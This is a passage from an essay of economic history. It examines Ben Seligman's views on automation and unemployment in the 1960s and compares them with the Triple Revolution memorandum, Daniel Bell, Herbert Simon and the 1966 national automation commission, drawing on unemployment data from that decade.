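The difference is smaller than it looks. Seligman valued craftsmanship and disliked repetitive toil as much as the committee did, but he expected automation to create more of that toil. In his 1960 report for the Retail Clerks, as Stabile quotes it, he also called more time for oneself and one's family necessary for "a rounded useful and satisfying life". A shorter working week would give people that time without taking away their jobs. The committee was readier than Seligman to accept that many people would have no job.

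In 1964 Seligman also shared much of the committee's forecast. He wrote in *Commentary* that within a decade or two relatively few people might supply the material needs of everyone else, and that the country should start reducing its work force. He dismissed as "archaic" the ethic that he who does not work shall not eat. This is hard to reconcile with the value he put on work in 1966. When he called for fewer workers, he did not address what the people left without work would lose besides their pay.

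The committee wanted a guaranteed income for everyone. By Stabile's account, Seligman favored payments in 1964 for people unlikely to work again, then supported Friedman's negative income tax in the book. Under such a tax, the government might set an income line of $3,000 a year and pay a family half of any shortfall. A family with no earnings would get $1,500, while one earning $2,000 would get $500, for a total of $2,500. Every family below the line would have a guaranteed minimum but would always be better off earning more. The committee, by contrast, wanted an income that was adequate by itself, which $1,500 might not be, and it did not explain how earnings would affect its payments. A negative income tax suits Seligman's belief in work better than the committee's plan does, because it adds to low wages as well as supporting people who have none.

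### Planning and the commission

Seligman shared the committee's interest in planning. Both looked to Europe, and he praised West Germany and Britain for trying to place factories where people needed jobs. He complained that American policy-makers found such ideas "much too suggestive of economic planning."

Seligman did not ask for licensing in *Commentary* or in his 1964 Senate statement. It would have been hard to reconcile with his account of the government's role, because the government would have been slowing a technology it was funding. He pointed out that Washington had paid for two-thirds of the $16 billion spent on research and development in 1962–63, and that military needs had driven much of the computer's early development.

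Seligman differed most from the memorandum over the proposed automation commission. The covering letter commended the idea but doubted it would do enough. In the statement printed with the hearing of 6 July 1964, Seligman called the same proposal "a decided step in the right direction" and urged Congress to act quickly. A month earlier, in *Commentary*, he had repeated a rumor that Johnson might set up an interdepartmental committee instead, and called that an elegant way to bury the issue.

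Seligman could support a commission and also think it insufficient without contradicting himself. The committee itself wanted planning agencies to begin by collecting data. But he told the senators that they needed to know much more about automation before they could design the right measures, whereas "The Triple Revolution" called for a new basis for distributing income based on what was already known. He was also writing as a union official about bills before Congress, where a demand to end the link between jobs and income would have been of little use.

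### Daniel Bell and Donald Michael

In August 1965 the sociologist Daniel Bell, who sat on the new commission, attacked the memorandum in The New York Review of Books. He said it was wrong to claim a radical break with earlier mechanization, and that its claim of an accelerating pace was unprovable and probably false. He agreed that unemployment was serious but denied that automation was the cause.

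Bell cited a Labor Department study of 36 large industries, which covered almost half of civilian employment, as evidence against the radical break. He reported that the study found computers unlikely in 16 of the industries over the next decade and likely only in the offices of another six. The other 14 might use computers in production, but eight of those, including oil refining and electric power, were already highly mechanized. He also cited a survey of 1,325,000 federal employees, which found that computers had displaced only 1,628 of them in three years. No more than 2 percent of the displaced, or about 33 people, had lost their jobs. The survey shows that a growing employer can absorb automation, but it is less informative about a steel mill with flat sales, and it does not count people whom the agencies would otherwise have hired.

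To assess the pace of change, Bell broke down by sector the familiar rise in productivity growth from 2 to 3 percent a year. Farms had made the largest gains, with output per hour growing by 5.7 percent a year between 1947 and 1959 as surplus workers left for better-paid factory jobs. In manufacturing the postwar rate was only 2.5 percent. This is a strong point against the memorandum, because cybernation should have appeared first in factories. Leon Keyserling, a liberal economist who supported most of Bell's argument, replied that recent gains in key industries had been considerably faster and would probably continue.

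Bell named Seligman and Theobald as writers who saw automation as a crisis that only drastic changes in the system could solve. Yet Bell used nearly the same arithmetic as Seligman. He multiplied 70 million workers by 3 percent productivity growth and found that the economy needed about 2 million new jobs a year to keep pace, almost exactly Seligman's figure. He concluded that output had to grow by 4.5 percent a year and had done so in only three of the last eight years. Like Seligman, he preferred public spending on housing, transport, medical care and education to tax cuts. They disagreed mainly about whether displaced workers could fill the jobs that faster growth would bring.

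Bell had also criticized Donald Michael of the Institute for Policy Studies, who had not signed the memorandum. In his pamphlet *Cybernation*, Michael (1962) had called the new technology a "silent conquest". Ferry's Center published the pamphlet, as Dissent's *Cybernation* noted. In his reply, printed in The New York Review of Books in November 1965, Michael said his view was related to the committee's but different. He had predicted that cybernation would "disrupt" the labor market, including by changing the content and status of jobs that people kept.

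Michael argued that productivity was too crude a measure to settle the question, and that national averages hid the industries cybernation had affected most. Firms had spent ten years learning to use computers and would now use them better, he argued, so past figures could not rule out larger effects later. He also doubted that the American economy could reach full employment without a war.

Bell answered in the same exchange that if nobody could predict how fast industries would adopt computers, Michael could not predict widespread disruption either. He cited Western European countries and Japan as having had full employment for ten years without war. He estimated that if every American plant ran at full capacity, GNP would rise by no more than 7 or 8 percent. With GNP at a little over $600 billion, that increase would be less than $50 billion, far less than the almost unlimited output the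 memorandum's argument depended on.

Michael was right that an average can hide a great deal of harm. His point supports Seligman's case about miners and dockworkers, who suffered real losses even if employment was growing elsewhere. But it lends little support to the claim that the whole economy was running out of jobs, because a national shortage of work should eventually appear in national figures.

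## The 1966 commission, Herbert Simon and the fall in unemployment

On 5 August 1964 Congress passed the automation bill that Seligman had supported, and Johnson signed it two weeks later. The law set up the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress, which had one year to find out how technical change was affecting employment and to recommend what government should do about it over the next ten years. The commission met for two days a month from January 1965.

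None of the commission's 14 members had signed the Triple Revolution memorandum. Howard Bowen, the chairman, was an economist. Robert Solow had advised Walter Heller's Council of Economic Advisers, and Daniel Bell attacked the memorandum in print while serving on the commission. Three members came from unions, including Walter Reuther of the United Auto Workers, where Seligman had once worked. Whitney Young led the National Urban League, a civil rights organization. Thomas Watson of IBM, one of the businessmen, replaced a member who had died. He dissociated himself from any recommendation involving computers because IBM made and sold them.

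### Why the commission blamed weak demand

The commission rejected the view that a glut of goods would soon make paid work obsolete. It had no direct way to measure the pace of technical change, so it relied on productivity growth, which had risen after the war. Output per hour doubles in 36 years at the earlier rate of 2 percent a year, and in about 24 years at the postwar rate of about 3 percent. But the earlier period included the Depression, and the postwar rate was only 2.5 percent when farming was excluded. The commission concluded that technical change had sped up, but without a sharp break from the past.

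The commission also asked how long inventions took to reach the market. Frank Lynn studied 20 major innovations for it and found that the average time from discovery to commercial use had fallen from 37 years early in the century to 14 after the Second World War. Edwin Mansfield studied 12 innovations in four industries and also found a lag of about 14 years, with up to 15 more before half the firms in an industry adopted the innovation. The commission admitted that these samples were small, but they suggest that any invention likely to matter much by 1975 was already visible in 1966.

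For unemployment, the commission used the same relation between output, productivity and jobs as Seligman had in 1964, and allowed for the slow fall in working hours. Its figures differ a good deal from his.

| Percent a year | Commission, for the late 1960s | Seligman, 1964 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Growth in people needing work | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| Decline in hours | 0.3 to 0.4 | not included |
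| Output growth needed | 4.3 to 4.4 | 6.2 |

The commission's 2.8 percent includes government workers, which lowers the figure for statistical reasons. Seligman's 3.6 percent came from a period of recovery. Output grew by 4.6 percent a year between 1960 and 1965, which on his figures was far too slow to keep unemployment from rising, yet unemployment fell from 5.6 to 4.1 percent. So his method was sound, but the numbers he put into it were too high.

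From 1953 to 1960, by contrast, output had grown by only 2.4 percent a year. The commission calculated that another 0.4 percent a year would have kept unemployment from rising over that period. That figure is too low. Unemployment rose by 2.7 points in about seven years, or roughly 0.4 points a year, so the commission was assuming that 1 percent more output would put 1 percent more of the labor force to work. It said in a footnote that this held only if productivity grew no faster than it actually had. But Okun had found that productivity grows faster when firms are busy. By his three-for-one rule, output in 1960 would have had to be about 8 percent higher to keep unemployment from rising, which required a little over 1 percent more growth a year. Total growth would then have been about 3.5 percent a year. That was the postwar average, so the commission's conclusion still holds.

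The commission wrote that technology "eliminates jobs, not work". It argued that new machines helped determine which workers lost their jobs, while total demand determined how many people were unemployed and for how long. Its displacement figures were as bad as anything in Seligman's work. An average of 3.9 million people were unemployed in 1964, but 14.1 million were unemployed at some point in the year, and between a third and a half of those had lost their jobs permanently or indefinitely. Technology was only one of the causes, as employers also moved, failed or lost customers.

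The commission explained why the unskilled suffered most by picturing the labor market as a line, with the workers most attractive to employers at the front. Employers hire from the front and stop when they have enough people. Schooling moves a person up the line, but how far down it employers hire depends on demand. When jobs are scarce, an employer may ask for a high school diploma to reduce the number of applicants, even if the work does not require one.

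The evidence from the recovery is consistent with this. In 1965 unemployment fell from 7.6 to 5.9 percent among people with eight years of schooling or less, from 4.8 to 4.1 percent among high school graduates, and only from 1.5 to 1.4 percent among college graduates. Killingsworth had doubted that new spending would favor less-skilled workers by much, but that year it did. However, the figures leave out people who had stopped looking for work, and the least educated were still about four times as likely as college graduates to be unemployed.

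Seligman's objection was partly about geography. In the Winter 1965 issue of Dissent, reprinted in *From the Vaults*, he wrote that old jobs evaporated while new ones were "in the future and elsewhere". A single national hiring line does not describe a miner in Harlan County well, because employers in Detroit can hire far down their own line without reaching him. The commission accepted this for coal miners and for farm workers, whose number had fallen from 8.2 million in 1947 to 4.8 million in 1964. It wrote that many of those who left had exchanged rural poverty for an urban ghetto.

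The commission was also cautious about the future. It noted that the economy had seldom, if ever, grown faster than 3.5 percent a year for long, and now needed to grow by more than 4 percent. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projected for the commission that employment would rise by 18.3 million between 1964 and 1975, while the number of laborers' jobs would stay about the same. Because the bureau assumed 3 percent unemployment in 1975, its projection cannot show that demand would be sufficient, but it does show a serious problem in how jobs would be distributed. If nonwhite workers kept the same share of each occupation, their unemployment rate in 1975 would be more than five times the national rate. Even if they continued to move into better jobs at the recent pace, their rate would be two and a half times the national rate.

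### Remedies close to Seligman's

The commission wanted unemployment at 3.5 percent or less by the beginning of 1967. It proposed that government become the employer of last resort for people whom employers would still not hire. An initial $2 billion would pay for 500,000 full-time jobs, or $4,000 a job, at no less than the federal minimum wage except perhaps for the young. That would have employed about one in six of the roughly 3 million people unemployed in early 1966. The commission listed 5.3 million useful jobs that people with few skills could do, including 1.2 million in hospitals and health services and 1.3 million in what it called national beautification. Seligman had wanted public works for several million people on the same principle. His program was larger because he expected ordinary demand to reduce unemployment less than the commission did.

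The commission and Seligman were even closer on income. Under the existing welfare system, a family usually lost a dollar of benefit for every dollar it earned. The commission asked Congress to study a "minimum income allowance" or negative income tax, which Seligman endorsed in his book that year. Estimates of the annual cost ran from $2 billion to more than $20 billion, depending on the income floor. But the commission had in mind mainly people who could not work, such as the old, the disabled and families without a breadwinner, and did not assume they were victims of automation.

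It also proposed a national computer system for matching workers to vacancies, and lasting help for families who had to move. Some barriers to employment were within a single city. Before the Los Angeles riots of 1965, one member had students travel by bus from Watts, a poor Black district, to various workplaces. Most trips took at least an hour and a half each way.

In their comments, the members disagreed on several points. Reuther and the other two union leaders, joined by Young and Anna Rosenberg Hoffman, complained that the report lacked urgency. Philip Sporn and Patrick Haggerty thought it gave technology too little credit. Sporn also opposed a federal takeover of the state employment offices because he feared it would produce uniform mediocrity. If voluntary listing of job vacancies failed, Reuther, Young and Albert Hayes wanted to deny unemployment insurance tax reductions to employers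 who refused to list theirs. Two years earlier, Seligman had suggested using the same tax to encourage listing.

None of these comments disputed that weak demand was the main cause of unemployment. Reuther's signature is the most significant because The American Interest describes him as moving toward the structural side as factory jobs disappeared.

Stabile records no comment by Seligman on the commission's report, but he says that Seligman's book discusses several earlier presidential and congressional committees on automation, which had achieved little. If Seligman expected the same of this commission, he had more reason to doubt that Congress would adopt its proposals than to object to the proposals themselves.

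### Simon's argument and the exchange in Dissent

Herbert Simon, of the Carnegie Institute of Technology, was hard for the pessimists to argue against because he expected more of computers than most of them did. In *The Shape of Automation* he called himself a technical radical and an economic conservative. Gray (1970), reviewing the book for a student newspaper, took this to mean that computers would be able to do anything a man could do, while the economy went on much as before.

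Economists usually reconcile the two halves of that position through comparative advantage. Suppose a machine can make 100 parts or serve two customers in an hour, and a worker can make five parts or serve one customer. The machine is better at both, but a firm that moves it from parts to customers gives up 50 parts for each customer served. If the firm moves the worker instead, it gives up only five. As long as machines are scarce, the firm produces more by keeping them on parts and having workers serve customers. This explains why there can still be work for people, but it does not show that the work will pay well or that a man who has made parts for 20 years can do it, which was Seligman's complaint.

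Robert Heilbroner, who wrote the foreword to Seligman's book, reviewed Simon's in March 1966 and raised a different objection, that people would eventually run out of things to buy. Akst quotes him extending Simon's forecast of family income from $28,000 early in the twenty-first century to $112,000 by 2045, and doubting that anyone could spend it "unless the economy is to become a collective vomitorium." His dates were too early because he had incomes doubling every 20 years, which requires annual growth of 3.5 percent, not the 3 percent he attributed to Simon.

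Simon answered in The New York Review of Books in May. He agreed that machines had displaced workers from farms and factories, but not from the labor market as a whole. He argued that economic institutions, not technology, determined the level of employment, since unemployment was below 4 percent and falling after half a century of technical advance at nearly the current pace. He asked whether Heilbroner would really find it hard to spend $14,000 a year, the average he expected for 1986. He predicted that the world's problems in his own and his children's generation would be problems of scarcity.

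Heilbroner had the weaker case for any period that mattered to policy in 1966, and he had praised the commission's report. But Simon's history was less reassuring than he made it sound. If employment depends on institutions, bad institutions can reduce it, and his half-century included the 1930s, when institutions failed to provide enough jobs for a decade.

That summer Simon turned to Seligman in "The Automation Bogy", complaining that alarm about automation was pushing more important items off the liberal agenda. In the opening, as printed in Dissent, he grouped Seligman with Heilbroner and others who imagined a future of either gorging or boredom. Dissent's July–August 1966 issue also carried a reply by Seligman. Simon's description fits some of what Seligman had written, including his 1964 forecast that relatively few people might soon supply everyone's material needs, but not his best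 material. The dockworkers and miners in Seligman's book had too little money, and Simon could have included them under poverty on his own list of real problems.

### Unemployment after the tax cut

The next three years provided a better test of both sides' arguments than was available in 1964. The figures below are annual averages from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. "Nonwhite" was the government's category, and most of the people in it were Black.

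| Unemployment rate (percent) | 1964 | 1966 | 1969 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All workers | 5.2 | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| Nonwhite workers | 9.6 | 7.3 | 6.4 |
| Teenagers, 16 to 19 | 16.2 | 12.8 | 12.2 |

Civilian employment rose from 69.3 million to 77.9 million over the same five years. It could not have risen if automation had been destroying jobs faster than the economy created them.

As the Council had forecast, the most vulnerable groups gained the most but remained badly off. Nonwhite unemployment fell by 3.2 percentage points but was still about twice the white rate. Teenage unemployment fell by 4 points, yet it was higher in 1969 than in 1957, even though the overall rate was lower. Something other than demand had therefore changed for teenagers. The postwar baby boom, which sent unusually large numbers of young people into the labor market, explains this at least as well as automation does.

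Killingsworth had expected skill shortages and inflation to set in before unemployment reached 4 percent. Consumer prices rose by 1.6 percent in 1965, 2.9 percent in 1966 and 5.5 percent in 1969. Inflation had become a problem by 1969, but it came when unemployment was at or below 4 percent, roughly the limit the Council had set. The commission's more ambitious target of 3.5 percent looks worse, because the economy reached it only in 1968, more than a year late, when prices were already rising by about 4 percent a year.

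A structuralist could attribute the fall in unemployment to the Vietnam war, but the growth of the armed forces accounts for only part of it. They grew from about 2.7 million in 1964 to 3.5 million in 1969. If the number of civilian jobs was fixed, an assumption that favors the structuralists, each extra serviceman meant one fewer person unemployed. Without the extra 800,000, unemployment in 1969 would then have been about 4.4 percent, nearly a point higher than the actual rate but still well below the 1964 level.

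War spending may explain part of the fall in unemployment. When Johnson announced a large increase in troops in July 1965, unemployment was 4.4 percent, down from 5.4 percent when he signed the tax cut. So about half of the eventual fall, to a low of 3.4 percent, came before the main buildup. Nobody can say how much further unemployment would have fallen in peacetime. But military orders create demand for workers as other spending does, and laborers hired by a helicopter plant were evidently employable. The war therefore gives little support to the claim that the unemployed could not fill the jobs, though it gives more to Donald Michael's doubt that American politics would sustain full employment without a war. Unemployment was back at 5.9 percent in 1971, as the war wound down and the government tried to restrain inflation.

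Changes in how the unemployed were counted mattered less. In 1967 the government raised the minimum age in its unemployment figures from 14 to 16 and tightened the test of whether a person was looking for work. The table uses the higher age throughout. The government also counted young people in the Neighborhood Youth Corps, a federal work program, as employed. Removing 80,000 people from the unemployed lowered the rate by about a tenth of a percentage point, so such rules would have had to remove some 1.4 million to account for the whole decline from 1964 to 1969.

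The unemployment rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for work, so it can be low even as more men give up. For the longer run, this is the strongest point in the argument that unemployment was structural.

### What later writers concluded

Early judgments of the warnings about automation were harsh. Brozen (1966), in *Automation*, pointed out that the ruinous unemployment predicted by the mathematician Norbert Wiener in 1949 was at least 17 years late. Charles Silberman of Fortune wrote that the memorandum's signers and others had "grossly exaggerated" the economic effects, according to Kirkus Reviews' notice of *The Myths of Automation*. According to The American Interest, the debate then stopped almost at once, and Americans had largely lost interest in automation by the time it began to do serious damage to industry after the recession of 1973–74.

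Akst pays more attention to less-skilled workers. The share of men outside the labor force tripled between 1960 and 2009, to 18 percent, although early retirement accounts for part of this. Over the 40 years to 2009, the median earnings of men aged 25 to 64 fell by 28 percent after inflation, and those of men without a high school diploma fell by 66 percent. The 66 percent figure overstates the loss to any given kind of worker, because the group without a diploma changed. In 1965 more than 40 percent of the labor force had not finished high school, so the group included many capable people. By 2009 it was much smaller, and its members probably had more disadvantages besides their lack of schooling.

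These losses resemble what Seligman feared for displaced men, but they came later than he expected and automation was not their only cause. Akst attributes them to some mixture of trade, technology and greater competition for jobs. The memorandum's forecast was partly right about factories but wrong about the economy as a whole. The American Interest reports that manufacturing productivity kept growing at close to 3 percent a year, while the rate for the whole economy was 2 percent or less. The number of factory jobs began to fall outright only around 2000, and some economists think trade and outsourcing caused most of that decline.

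Stabile thinks Seligman was most farsighted about unions. When Seligman asked in 1966 whether they faced declining power, many economists believed the opposite. Sumner Slichter had described an economy in which employees were the most influential group, and John Kenneth Galbraith treated unions as a counterweight to big business. Seligman disagreed, writing in a 1964 review of a book on labor that coffee at the White House did not make union leaders partners in government, and that companies still tried to get rid of unions whenever they could. He had also described how meatpacking companies fled the unions, and Stabile sees the same pattern in companies that later moved production abroad.

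Seligman was right that unions would decline. They represented more than a quarter of American workers in the mid-1960s and about a tenth by the 2020s. It is less certain that automation caused the decline. Canadian employers could buy the same machines, yet about three in ten Canadian workers still belong to unions. Labor law and the resistance of American employers, which Seligman also described, probably account for much of the difference between the two countries.
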